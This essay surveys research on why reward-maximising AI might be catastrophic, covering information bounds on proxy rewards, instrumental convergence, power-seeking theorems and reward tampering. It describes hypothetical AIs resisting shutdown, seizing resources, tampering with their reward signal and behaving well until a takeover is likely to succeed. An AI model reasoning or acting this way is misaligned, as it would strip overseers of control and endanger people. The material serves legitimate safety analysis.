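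To define a catastrophe, Marklund and colleagues compare two agents. One follows an uninformed policy, such as a neural network with random settings, which contains no information about the environment or the true reward. A humanoid robot controlled by such a network would fall over and lie there. A coding agent at a grid operator would probably not get a single change accepted, so the grid would run as before. The other agent is extremely capable and maximises an uninformed reward, such as one that a random network assigns to camera images. It would rearrange the world into whatever happened to score highly, and the result would probably look nothing like the world people want. The capable agent would therefore do far more damage than the incompetent one.

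The paper defines a catastrophe as an expected true reward below a threshold, which can be anywhere between these two levels. This definition is relative to how things stood before, so a regional blackout could count as a catastrophe without threatening humanity.

The amount of information in the proxy r̂ is its mutual information with the true reward r\*, written I(r\*; r̂). This is the average number of bits that knowing one reveals about the other. The answer to a yes-or-no question reveals at most one bit. If the designers convey their wishes in a message of k bits, whether as code, ratings or written principles, the mutual information cannot exceed k. So if a safe proxy needs a million bits of mutual information, the designers' message must be at least a million bits long.

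Theorem 1 gives a minimum for any proxy that keeps a maximiser above the threshold:

I(r\*; r̂) ≥ D / p

Here p is the highest expected attainability of any outcome. The attainability of an outcome is the greatest probability with which any policy could bring it about, and its expected value is the average over the environments the agent might turn out to be in. D is a KL divergence, which measures in bits how far one probability distribution is from another. In this case it compares two weighted coins:

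D = v log₂(v/q) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − q))

The first coin lands heads with probability v, the safety threshold. The second lands heads with probability q, which is the average true reward from maximising an uninformed reward, plus half its standard deviation. With v = 0.5 and q = 0.001, D is 0.5 × 8.97 − 0.5 × 1.00, or about 4 bits.

A simplified version of the proof, adapted from one in the paper, shows why the theorem divides D by p. Suppose one outcome in a thousand is safe, and all the outcomes are sorted at random into a million groups. Only one group will be attainable, and the designers do not know which. The agent will choose the outcome in that group with the highest proxy reward. For that outcome to be safe half the time, the proxy must contain about 4 bits of information about the group. Since information about one group reveals nothing about another, the designers have to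 provide 4 bits for each of the million groups.

In the power-grid example, D reflects how rare acceptable futures are among all conceivable ones. The attainability is tiny because no agent can make a year's sensor readings match one exact record. The readings depend on the weather and on when millions of people switch on their kettles. The designers therefore need, in effect, an enormous contingency plan, with another safe outcome for each one that proves unattainable.

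With D at 4 bits, the minimum depends almost entirely on the attainability:

| Highest expected attainability | Minimum information | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 8 bits | 1 byte |
| 1 in a thousand | 4,000 bits | 500 bytes |
| 1 in a million | 4 million bits | half a megabyte |
| 1 in a trillion | 4 trillion bits | half a terabyte |
| 1 in a billion billion | 4 billion billion bits | half a million terabytes |

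Half a megabyte is about the length of a book, and designers could easily supply that much. Half a terabyte fits on a cheap hard drive, and developers already train language models on more text than that, although only part of it is information about what people want. Half a million terabytes would be prohibitive. The theorem holds in every row, so its practical importance depends on how small the attainability is. The value of q matters much less, since making it a thousand times smaller raises D only from 4 bits to 9.

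Marklund and colleagues think the numbers for a real coding agent would be prohibitive. They suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that the contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. But the terabytes measure the length of a complete record of the future, whereas D depends on how rare the good records are. For D to reach a terabyte with the threshold at 0.5, q would have to be a decimal with nearly five trillion zeros after the point. It could be that small, because almost every conceivable record is gibberish. They do not estimate q or the attainability for any real system, however.

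### Do the assumptions hold?

Theorem 1 assumes that the true reward of each outcome is independent of the true reward of every other outcome. Under this assumption, we could know that people dislike a 60-minute blackout and still have no evidence about how they feel about a 61-minute one. In reality, people's preferences about similar outcomes are related, so a designer can grade an immense number of outcomes with one short rule, such as giving a low reward to every outcome with a blackout.

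Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and partly relax the assumption in Theorem 2, which groups outcomes into cells. All outcomes in a cell have the same true reward, while the rewards of different cells remain independent. The formula stays the same, except that p is now the highest expected attainability of any cell, where a cell's attainability is the agent's best chance of reaching an outcome in that cell.

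They argue that this does not help much, because similar outcomes tend to be about equally attainable. In the extreme case, the outcomes in a cell are either all attainable or all unattainable, and the cell is then no easier to reach than a single outcome. But a cell might contain a million outcomes, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. If they are attainable only together, the minimum is still 4 million bits. If each is attainable independently of the others, the chance that at least one is attainable is 63 percent, and the minimum falls to about 6 bits. A power grid seems closer to the second case, because an operator cannot produce one particular log but can nearly always produce one of the many in which the lights stay on.

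If the minimum were low, the theorem would no longer rule out a short message, but a short message might still not be enough. Marklund and colleagues could also reply that "the lights stay on" is not a real cell, because it includes futures in which the agent kept them on by some terrible method. The designers would have to split it into smaller cells until people were indifferent between all the outcomes in each. The disagreement is therefore about how finely the future must be divided before the differences within each cell are unimportant. Nobody knows the answer for a power grid, and it would be harder to find for the world.

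The theorem also needs people's preferences to be independent of what a capable agent could attain, so that the preferences carry no information about it. Nobody seems to have published a reply to the paper by early December 2026, but Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) returned to the subject in November with *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, which bears on this assumption. They point out that the world as it stands already contains information about what people want, because people have long worked to improve it and still do, and because evolution has fitted their preferences to it. People need oxygen, for example, because they evolved on a planet whose air contains it.

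The November paper therefore measures a catastrophe by how much of this benefit an agent destroys. The scale runs from the value of a future unrelated to human preferences up to the value of the future if nobody deploys the agent. In a small worked example these values are 0 and 7.8, so an agent that achieved 3.9 would have destroyed half of the benefit. The paper does not re-prove the March theorem for a world of this kind. Its observation gives some reason to expect less harm from an agent that can reach only states close to the present one, since those states share much of what is good about the present. It is less reassuring about a superintelligence, which could reach states very far from the present.

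The March theorem also describes an unusually rigid situation, in which the designers choose the reward once, before the agent learns about its environment, and never correct it. The agent then knows exactly what each policy would lead to and picks the one with the highest reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that a sufficiently constrained agent can do better than an uninformed policy even with a poor proxy, and they suggest that designers might avoid the problem by updating the reward while the agent works.

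Marklund and colleagues present their results as applying to any objective that modern AI companies produce. But a trained model, like the shield-collecting agent, may not pursue the objective it was trained on. Companies also typically release models with frozen weights, meaning that the numbers that determine their behaviour no longer change, and Marklund and colleagues leave the question of when such models are safe to future work. For now, the theorem applies to a language model only to the extent that the model acts as if it were maximising its training reward.

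## Why might AIs with very different goals all seek resources and avoid being switched off?

Each disaster described so far came from a particular flaw in a reward. For example, the farms got all the water because the designers had left out the homes. Another argument for catastrophe depends much less on the particular flaw. An AI that makes paperclips and an AI that proves theorems have different goals, but both would do better with more computers, and neither can do anything after someone switches it off. If nearly every goal gives an AI reasons to seek resources and avoid being switched off, designers can't remove the danger by correcting flaws one at a time.

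### The goals that many agents might share

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that an advanced AI may cause harm even if its goal is harmless. He expected such systems to improve themselves and to express their goals as a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, much as a reward function does. They would then stop anyone from changing that function, protect themselves from damage and acquire resources. He called these tendencies drives and expected them in systems of any design "unless explicitly counteracted".

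Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, kept the idea of AI "drives" but disliked the word, because it suggests an inner urge. People fill in tax returns, for example, to avoid trouble that would get in the way of most other things they want, not because they have an urge to do it. His instrumental convergence thesis holds that certain instrumental goals would improve an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of final goals (those it pursues for their own sake) in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discusses five such instrumental goals and gives exceptions to each.

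| Instrumental goal | Why it helps with almost any final goal | An exception |
|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation | An AI that is still running can go on working towards its goal | An AI that can copy itself need not protect any one copy |
| Keeping its final goals | Its future self will work for the present goal only if it still has that goal | Others will make deals only with an AI that has visibly adopted the goal of keeping its promises |
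| Better thinking | It makes better decisions | It can already get reliable expert advice |
| Better technology | It gets more from the same materials | The technology costs more to develop than it would save |
| Resources | Matter and energy can serve almost any project | Rivals already hold everything within reach |

An AI can seek resources and avoid being switched off because doing so helps it achieve its goal, even if it has no fear of death or love of wealth. As Russell puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. This reasoning applies only if the goal extends into the future and the AI can help achieve it by continuing to run. A robot whose only goal is to deliver some boxes has no reason to avoid being switched off once it has delivered the last one.

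The case for keeping final goals is less obvious. Suppose programmers want to change an AI's goal from making paperclips to making stamps. The AI can predict that it will make fewer paperclips after the change, so its present goal gives it a reason to resist. The same reasoning can also favour giving the goal up. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, imagines a more powerful AI that asks the paperclip maker to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the paperclip maker agrees, the more powerful AI will maintain a mountain of 10^17 paperclips. If it refuses, the more powerful AI will destroy it and every paperclip in sight. The paperclip maker accepts because this will result in more paperclips.

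Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. An agent that drops a goal no longer has it, so it isn't failing to take the means to any goal it has. This may be right in general, but it is less persuasive when applied to a reward maximiser, which compares whole policies by their expected return before it acts. If it uses its present reward function to make the comparison, a policy that leads to fewer paperclips scores badly, even if the agent would no longer value paperclips afterwards.

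Bales and colleagues cite Salib's argument that an AI may see self-improvement as a risk because it may be unable to control the goals of its improved successor. The AI would then face the same alignment problem as its designers. An objection to one of the five goals need not apply to the others, and resources and survival matter most for the argument about catastrophe.

Bostrom argues that even an AI with a modest goal could use more resources than the goal seems to require. An AI that cared only about its home planet could use the rest of the universe to build defences around the planet and computers to plan how best to use it. This would take little effort, because a single self-copying space probe could start the process. An AI that wanted exactly 32 paperclips could use extra resources to check again and again that it had made 32. Bostrom adds that this holds only if the AI has nothing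 better to do and can get the resources without giving up anything that matters to it.

### Can a very intelligent AI have a foolish goal?

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. If he is right, a superintelligence would not necessarily have good final goals, which makes these shared goals more worrying. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. An agent can use that skill for any end, including counting the grains of sand on a beach. He allows for minor exceptions, such as a mind that urgently wants to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long.

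The thesis fits David Hume's view that action requires a desire as well as beliefs. On that view, a machine could know everything about ethics and still care only about the digits of pi. But Bostrom does not rely on Hume, because even if moral beliefs can motivate action, a strong enough desire for something else might override them.

The orthogonality thesis is about which AIs are possible, not which ones engineers are likely to build. Bostrom did think an AI with a simple goal would be easier to build than one with humanlike values. Language models, which learn from human text, have made that less obvious.

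The philosophers Müller and Cannon argued in 2021 that the case for catastrophe uses "intelligence" in two senses. One premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. That premise requires general intelligence, which covers everything people can do with their minds. The other premise is orthogonality, which is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end. General intelligence includes the ability to think about ends, so a generally intelligent machine could work out that turning people into paperclips is wrong and change its goal.

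Müller and Cannon give the example of a superintelligent Go player. Those who warn of catastrophe readily suppose it would realise that it cannot win if someone turns it off, and even that killing all humans would improve its chances, but never that killing all humans has negative utility. Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to assume the machine would have some of these thoughts and not others.

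Häggström replies that the machine can consider all of these claims, but considering a claim is different from accepting it. A more intelligent machine is less likely to accept that the moon is made of green cheese, because the claim is false. If the machine measures utility only in games won, it is also false that killing people has negative utility when this doesn't change the number of wins. If utility were instead defined as pleasure minus suffering, the machine would agree that killing everyone lowers utility, but this would not affect what it does. To judge whether another goal was better than winning at Go, it would need a standard for "better", and its only standard is the number of games it wins.

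Häggström accepts that his reply would fail if objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and whoever knows them is compelled to act on them. He doubts that all three are true but does not rule it out. Even then people might not be safe, because if the true morality required only that pleasure be maximised, a superintelligence might replace human beings with matter arranged to feel more of it.

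Häggström also admits to some circularity. When the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked why a paperclip maximiser could not see that preserving ecosystems was a worthier goal, Häggström answered that if it did, its goal had never simply been paperclips. This answer is true by definition, and it leaves open whether a generally intelligent machine would have a fixed goal, which Mitchell doubts. Bales and colleagues offer some evidence from history, where people have threatened large parts of humanity without the self-examination that Müller and Cannon expect. General intelligence evidently doesn't guarantee decent goals in people, although even tyrants' goals have been less alien than maximising paperclips.

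### A theorem about keeping options open

Bostrom and Omohundro argued informally, from examples. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), Turner, Smith and colleagues looked for a proof. They used the standard reinforcement learning setting, with a finite number of states, and asked what the best policy tends to look like when the reward function is unknown.

They define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

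Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(s) − R(s)]

Here R is a reward function, E is the average over reward functions, and V\*(s) is the highest expected return the agent can get under R starting from state s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for being in s now, because the agent can no longer affect it. The factor in front turns a total over time into an average per step, which stays finite as γ approaches 1.

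Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent in a shutdown state stays there forever, so the state's power is 0.5, the average of one random number. If the agent can either stay where it is or move to one other state and stay there, it gets the higher of two random numbers, so the power is 0.67 on average. With nine such states to choose from, the power is 0.9.

The theorem concerns what is best under "most" reward functions, and "most" needs a definition because there are infinitely many of them. Turner and colleagues take any one reward function and shuffle which state gets which reward, in every possible way. They then compare two actions by counting the shuffled versions in which each is better. An action tends to be optimal if its count is at least as high as the other's, whichever reward function one starts with.

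*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) uses the video game Pac-Man to illustrate how most reward assignments can favour survival. The player can die at once by running into a ghost, or survive and end up with a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign rewards of 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. Death gets the 10 in two of them, so surviving is the better choice in the other four.

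The proof matches each reward function under which death is best with two different ones under which survival is best. Swapping the rewards of death and the cherry makes the cherry best, and swapping those of death and the apple makes the apple best. The same method works for whole regions of an environment. If one region contains a copy of another plus something extra, then under suitable conditions every reward function that favours the smaller region has a shuffled counterpart that favours the larger one.

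With a few more assumptions we can turn the votes into a probability. Consider a very patient agent, which cares only about its average reward in the long run. It can end up in a shutdown state or in any of n other states, and it can stay for ever in whichever it chooses. The rewards of these n + 1 states are independent random numbers from the same continuous distribution, so ties are negligible. The agent goes to the state with the highest reward. Since nothing distinguishes the states in advance, each has the same chance of being the highest, and the chance that shutdown is best is

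1 / (n + 1).

The chance that shutdown is the best option for a randomly chosen goal is 50 percent with one alternative, 33 percent with two (as in Pac-Man), 10 percent with nine, and 0.1 percent with 999.

The result depends on how much the agent values future reward. Suppose the agent can reach the n states only by crossing a corridor where it cannot stay. An agent with γ = 0 considers only immediate reward, so it compares the reward for shutdown with the reward for being in the corridor. It prefers shutdown half the time, however many states lie beyond the corridor.

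Turner and colleagues conclude that agents that maximise average reward would generally stop people from deactivating them, if they physically could. They also conjecture, without proving it, that patient agents would tend to accumulate resources in ways that harm others. They write that nobody yet understands formally when power-seeking policies disempower other agents. Their theorems cover only optimal policies in environments the agent can fully observe.

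Turner and Tadepalli removed the requirement that the agent be optimal and considered any decision-maker with a setting that can redirect it from one outcome to another. If each setting that leads to death has n variants of its own that lead to survival, then at least n times as many settings lead to survival as to death. This condition holds for a reward maximiser, but also for a program that takes a number from 1 to 6 and dies only on a 1. It does not hold for a program that always chooses death. The extension matters because no real system is optimal, but it also shows that "seeking power" means little here, since the six-number program survives on five of its numbers without seeking anything in the ordinary sense.

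In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023), Krakovna and Kramár consider only goals that are consistent with the rewards an agent received in training. They prove, under some simplifying assumptions, that an agent that has learned one of these goals is likely to avoid shutdown when given the choice in a new situation.

### What the theorem leaves out

Thorstad thinks much of the argument for catastrophe conflates claims that need separate support. An agent might not pursue power even if power would be useful for its goals. It might also pursue power, but not so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad writes that he has many uses for money but would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and the welfare of others. Most people seek some money, but hardly anyone seeks control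 of the world, partly because the idea doesn't appeal to them.

He objects that the theorem addresses the wrong one of these claims. It shows that agents tend to avoid shutdown, but the argument holds only if they seek control over people. In the theorem, power means only the ability to achieve goals, so an agent that wants to save the whales has as much reason to seek it as one that wants paperclips. The criticism is fair, but avoiding shutdown is serious in itself, because an otherwise minor flaw in an AI's reward can keep doing damage if the AI prevents people from stopping it.

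One of Thorstad's objections uses an example he calls Dreamland. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with a large network of states in which the AI does something harmless, such as counting sheep. The AI can move freely within Dreamland but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything outside, and by the theorem's logic most reward functions favour going there. In the small case above, with nine ordinary states, one shutdown state and 990 dream states, a dream state has a 99 percent chance of being best. By this reasoning, designers could make an AI safe by telling it about Dreamland.

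Nobody believes this would work, because a sophisticated agent would see that the ways of counting sheep are all much alike and give the dream states about the same reward. Dreamland would then count as one option, not 990. But this means we can't find out how many options an agent has by counting states, and the original argument that agents would avoid shutdown relied on that count. The same difficulty arose in deciding how finely to divide the futures of the power grid.

 

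Dreamland is a serious problem only for arguments that count states, and Omohundro and Bostrom did not argue that way. An AI whose goal is to make paperclips would avoid Dreamland because it contains no paperclips, and it would have the same reason to gather metal however we divided the world into states.

Thorstad also doubts that we can learn anything about a real agent by shuffling its rewards. In his example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers gives a person who prefers robbery, but it does not follow that he could easily have been that person. If he adds blackmail and murder to the options, a crime has the highest value in three quarters of the shuffles, but he is no more likely to commit one. In an earlier working paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) made the related point that people will choose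 how to design and train an AI, so what happens under an arbitrary reward is not what we most need to know.

The rewards that people write may be very untypical of rewards in general, and the vase shows how large the difference can be. Turner and colleagues suggest that optimal policies tend not to break a vase at once, because a broken vase leaves the agent with fewer options. Yet the delivery robot breaks the vase. Its designers gave the same reward to a room with an intact vase and the same room with a broken one, while shuffling treats the two as separate states with separate rewards. Here the untypical reward was the more dangerous one, so Thorstad's point does not by itself make AI safer.

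The philosopher Dmitri Gallow asked what follows if an AI's desires are random. According to Thorstad's summary, Gallow found biases only towards keeping options open, keeping present desires and leaving less of the future to chance. None of these is a bias towards dominating people. Disempowering humanity might even close off options, since it would leave the AI with fewer agents to interact with. Bales and colleagues point out that this result has the same weakness as the theorem it is meant to limit. Nobody will build an AI by drawing its desires at random, so what matters is which goals training produces. The shield-collecting agent's designers did not choose its goal, but the goal was not random, since shields had been useful in training.

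### How much risk is power worth?

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tries to defend what is right in the thesis that AIs with very different goals would all seek power. He drops the assumption that an agent collects a reward at every step, and instead considers one that makes a series of choices leading to a final outcome. One position gives the agent more power than another if, from there, it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over final outcomes.

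Tarsney proves that if one position offers everything another does and something more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. If it also widens the range of possible outcomes in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it, whatever its goals, as long as it is not indifferent between all outcomes. Survival roughly fits this pattern, because a destroyed agent can no longer affect the future, and a surviving agent can usually produce the same outcome by doing nothing. Free information also fits, because an agent can always ignore it.

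Gallow warned that some definitions of power make it trivially true that power is useful, because an ability that helps with your goals and has no downside can never be bad to have. Tarsney answers that his results are also informative about choices that do have a downside, since an agent that gains from a stronger position will accept some risk to reach it. But he concedes that real choices are rarely so simple, because most open some possibilities and close others.

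He then proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. His proof compares two kinds of control, which we can illustrate with ten possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome, and the other nine are then equally likely. In the other, it can make any one outcome three times as likely as each of the rest. The table gives the expected utility of each position for two agents that rate every outcome as either 0 or 1.

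| Agent | Can rule out one outcome | Can favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Dislikes one outcome and is happy with the other nine | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Wants one outcome and has no use for the other nine | 0.11 | 0.25 |

An agent that is easy to please prefers to rule out the worst outcomes, while one that is hard to please prefers to favour the best. We cannot say which position is more powerful, in a sense that predicts the agent's choice, unless we know which kind of agent it is.

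This problem disappears if an agent can get absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better, whatever the agent's goal, and Tarsney shows that nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. The thesis therefore predicts most about an AI that has a good chance of overwhelming everyone else. It predicts much less in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people are far from controlling everything and a bid for more power is risky. Tarsney adds that one agent's power need not come at another's expense. If several friends order a pizza and each would accept any topping another suggested, each has absolute power over the pizza. Conflict arises when agents want different things and will not give way.

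An agent may still not try to seize absolute power if the attempt is too risky. Suppose it expects a utility of u if it cooperates with people, 1 if it seizes control and 0 if it tries and fails. It gains from trying only if its chance of success is greater than u. An agent that expects 0.95 from cooperating would therefore need a chance above 95 percent, while one that expects only 0.01 would try with a chance of 2 percent.

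An AI has more reason to risk seizing control if its reward has no upper limit. Suppose it gets one point per paperclip and expects to make a million if it cooperates, but 10^20 if it controls the Earth's resources. Even if failure would leave it with none, it gains from trying whenever its chance of success is above one in 100 trillion. An AI that wants only 32 paperclips, and is 99.9 percent sure of getting them by cooperating, gains from trying only if its chance of success is above 99.9 percent. A limit on the reward therefore removes the reason to gamble, but a superintelligence that could take control at no risk might still do so for the last 0.1 percent, as with Bostrom's endless checking.

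Competing values would help only if they had enough weight. Suppose the designers subtract 10^15 points if the AI disempowers people. That is a billion times what it earns by cooperating, but still negligible beside the reward for 10^20 paperclips. Thorstad calls this kind of misalignment "rapid swamping": an agent values some achievable goal so highly that it outweighs the harm of disempowering humanity. If the reward for paperclips were capped at 32 points, a penalty of 1,000 would make the attempt not worthwhile, however likely it was to succeed.

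An agent's instrumental goals also depend on its time horizon. *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (Fourie, 2025) treats these goals as conditional, arising when designers impose an end on a system that pursues it over a long period in a particular environment. An agent that plans only two seconds ahead has no reason to acquire resources that would take a year to become useful.

The broad version of the thesis, that almost any intelligent AI would try to disempower people, lacks adequate support, but a conditional version survives the objections. An AI that cares about the distant future, has no effective limit on its reward and gives too little weight to people's control over their own lives would seek overwhelming power if it had a realistic chance of getting it. Experiments are needed to find out whether trained models are like this, and an AI that was unsure of its own reward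 might reason differently about being switched off. But a strict reward maximiser has no values apart from its reward. Its designers would have to build the scruples that keep Thorstad from robbing a bank into that reward, with enough weight to outweigh everything the AI could do with the money.

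## Would a reward maximiser seize control of its own reward?

Even designers who built those scruples into the reward would be relying on the AI to leave the reward alone. The reward reaches the AI through some physical process, such as a camera, a computer program or a person pressing a button, and an AI that can affect the world may be able to affect that process too. Researchers call this reward tampering, or wireheading. The term "wireheading" comes from experiments in which rats could press a button to stimulate the pleasure centre of their own brains. The rats quickly became addicted and even forgot to eat and sleep, as Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) recount in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. The boat that circled the lagoon would have been tampering if it had rewritten the scoreboard, but it earned its points under the rules of the game.

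### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau asked what an ideally intelligent agent would do if it could falsify its own inputs. They imagined a delusion box, a device between the agent and the rest of the world that can rewrite whatever the agent observes. At each step, the agent chooses an action in the world and a program for the box to run. The box initially passes everything on unchanged.

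The four agents are variations on AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment consistent with what it has seen so far and picks the action with the highest expected value. No real computer could run AIXI. The four agents differ mainly in what they maximise.

| Agent | What it maximises | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learner | The reward in its observations, between 0 and 1 | Sets the reward permanently to 1 |
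| Goal seeker | Reaching a goal quickly, as judged from its observations | Shows itself the observations that count as success |
| Predictor | Correct predictions of its next observation | Shows itself a sequence that is easy to predict |
| Knowledge seeker | Ruling out wrong theories of its environment | Avoids relying on it, because it learns little from data it wrote itself |

The reinforcement learner does not need to be certain that the box exists. Let p be the probability that it does, and r̄ the average reward the agent expects if it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least p. Ring and Orseau generously assume that honest work would earn the full reward of 1 if there were no box, so honest work is worth at most pr̄ + (1 − p). The agent therefore starts using the box, at the latest, when

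p > 1 / (2 − r̄).

The threshold is 67 percent if honest work earns 0.5 and 91 percent if it earns 0.9, so an agent that is already doing well has to be surer of the box before it gives up its work.

In a second version, the environment can also overwrite the agent's code. The reinforcement learner now gets the maximum reward at every step and can lose it only if something changes its code. Ring and Orseau argue that, in a simplified case, its best behaviour is then the same as that of an agent whose only aim is to survive. The agent is well placed to survive because it falsifies only its reward and still receives accurate information about everything else. They contrast this with human drug users, who lose some of their ability to reason.

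Ring and Orseau suggest that the knowledge seeker may be the most suitable design for a generally intelligent machine. It would avoid the delusion box, but nothing in its utility function protects people, and it might well learn a lot from harmful experiments like the tumour trials in Russell's story.

### Two explanations for the same reward

Ring and Orseau gave their agents a box and assumed they would learn about it. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an advanced agent would look for a way to tamper with its reward, even if its designers had measured exactly the right thing. Cohen explains the argument step by step in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

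Suppose people have a magic box that displays a number between 0 and 1 measuring how good the world is compared with how good it could be. The box is always right, so its number leaves nothing out. The designers point a camera at the box, a program reads the number in the picture, and the agent receives that number as its reward. Nobody can give the agent a complete model of the world, so it has to learn which actions raise the number.

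Two hypotheses fit every reward the agent has received so far, as long as nothing has come between the box and the camera. The box hypothesis is that the reward is the number the box displays, and the camera hypothesis is that it is the number the camera records. Cohen thinks an advanced agent would consider both hypotheses because people can think of both.

The agent can test the two hypotheses by holding a sheet of paper in front of the camera. If the paper has a 1 on it and the box displays 0.6, the box hypothesis predicts a reward of 0.6 and the camera hypothesis predicts 1. The reward is 1, because the program reads whatever is in the picture. Yudkowsky's smile detector also had two rules that fitted the same data, but its designers could have added labelled examples that favoured the rule they wanted. This experiment favours the rule the designers do not want, because that rule correctly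 describes how the reward reaches the agent. According to Cohen and colleagues, the agent may conclude that people were satisfied by the sending of the reward itself, and "no observation can refute that".

A rational agent runs the test only if it expects to gain from it. Suppose honest work earns 0.6 per step and running the test means giving up one step's reward. The agent thinks the camera hypothesis has only a 1 percent chance of being right, but if it is right, the agent can earn 1 per step from then on, which is 0.4 more than honest work. Over T further steps, the expected gain is 0.01 × 0.4 × T, which exceeds the 0.6 given up once T is above 150. An agent that cares about only the next five rewards would therefore not run the test, while one that plans for a million steps would expect to gain about 4,000.

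The designers could hold up the paper themselves during training and press a button to signal that the reward doesn't count. In the interview, Cohen replies that a slightly longer version of the camera hypothesis would still fit the training data: the reward is what the camera sees, except when someone presses the button. He thinks that many such complications might make the hypothesis too complex for the agent to give it much weight, and would like researchers to investigate this.

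### Why guarding a number would harm people

An agent that accepts the camera hypothesis gets the most reward by keeping a 1 in front of the camera for as long as possible. Putting a piece of paper with a 1 on it there takes almost no effort, but people will want to remove it because the agent has stopped doing its job, and they may switch the agent off. The plan with the highest expected return therefore includes preventing both. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans*, a summary of the research, gives the example of an agent that glues a photograph of a smiling person to its camera and might then eliminate any real person who could take it down.

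Once people are no longer a threat, rarer dangers to the agent's reward remain, such as a comet. Cohen imagines that the agent could raise its chance of keeping the maximum reward for the next million years from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷. If each year's reward is 1 and a failure would lose every year's reward, the improvement is worth 0.9 of a year's reward. The agent will do this even if it takes an enormous amount of energy, because its reward doesn't depend on how much energy it uses. Like Bostrom's AI that keeps recounting its 32 paperclips, the agent can always make its reward slightly more secure. People need some of the same energy to grow food, so they would die as a side effect, like the broken vase, even though the agent's only goal is a number.

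The interviewer suggested that the agent could more easily change its own program so that the memory cell holding the reward always contained a 1. Cohen answered that the agent would also have to secure the computer, because people could otherwise shut it down the next day. He also does not expect other advanced AIs to be reliable guards. If they were also reward maximisers, the agent could offer them maximum reward for ever in return for not interfering, and they would have no reason to refuse. This argument assumes that they would believe the offer.

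Bengio and colleagues draw on this work when they write that reward tampering combined with self-preservation is the optimal strategy for maximising reward, if it is feasible. Feasibility can change over time. Suppose an agent has 100,000 steps left. It earns 0.6 per step for honest work and would earn 1 per step if it controlled the signal. If it tries to take control and fails, it is shut down and earns nothing more. Its chance of success is 30 percent now but will be 95 percent after 1,000 steps, because by then people will have given it more access.

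| Plan | Expected return |
|---|---|
| Work honestly throughout | 60,000 |
| Try to seize the signal now | 30,000 |
| Work honestly for 1,000 steps, then try | 94,650 |

The prospect of tampering later gives the agent a reason to behave well until then. During those 1,000 steps it acts exactly like an agent that will never tamper, so people would learn very little about its later behaviour by testing it. This also makes the theory hard to refute, because both its supporters and its opponents would predict that a weak agent behaves well.

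### Which assumptions might fail?

The argument depends on six assumptions. In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, an essay written for a prize competition, Cohen estimates the chance that each one fails. He deliberately chose optimistic figures, so they may be well above what he believes. The estimates apply to very advanced agents whose developers are not trying to avoid the problem.

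| Assumption | How it could fail | Cohen's optimistic odds |
|---|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person | It earns reward without ever asking where reward comes from | 10% that it fails for at least 5% of agents |
| It weighs the costs and benefits of learning rationally | Its designers make it pessimistic about the unfamiliar, or keep it close to human behaviour | 40% that it fails for at least 40% |
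| It has no strong built-in bias towards the hypothesis the designers intended | It has only ever seen a chessboard | 25% that it fails for at least 35% |
| Testing the hypotheses costs little | It cares only about the next few rewards, or has stopped learning | 30% that it fails for at least 30% |
| If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, it is probably possible for an agent with enough options | The designers seal the AI and its operator in a room together | 15% that it fails for at least 10% |
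| An advanced agent can beat a less capable one at a game, if winning is possible | No AI ever becomes that capable | 5% that it fails for at least 1% |

Critics have mainly attacked the first assumption, which Cohen considers one of the safest. Turner, in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that an agent trained by common methods need not choose reward over the task itself. Whether this is true is a question for experiments on trained models. Cohen replies with the example of an agent that has to play a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it must use its first attempts to work out what earns points and then pursue that. He thinks an agent that gets far more reward than any person, in many kinds of situation, must be trying to get reward. This is persuasive for an agent that has to discover its task from the reward as it works, but less so for one that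 is given its task in plain words and sees no reward while it works.

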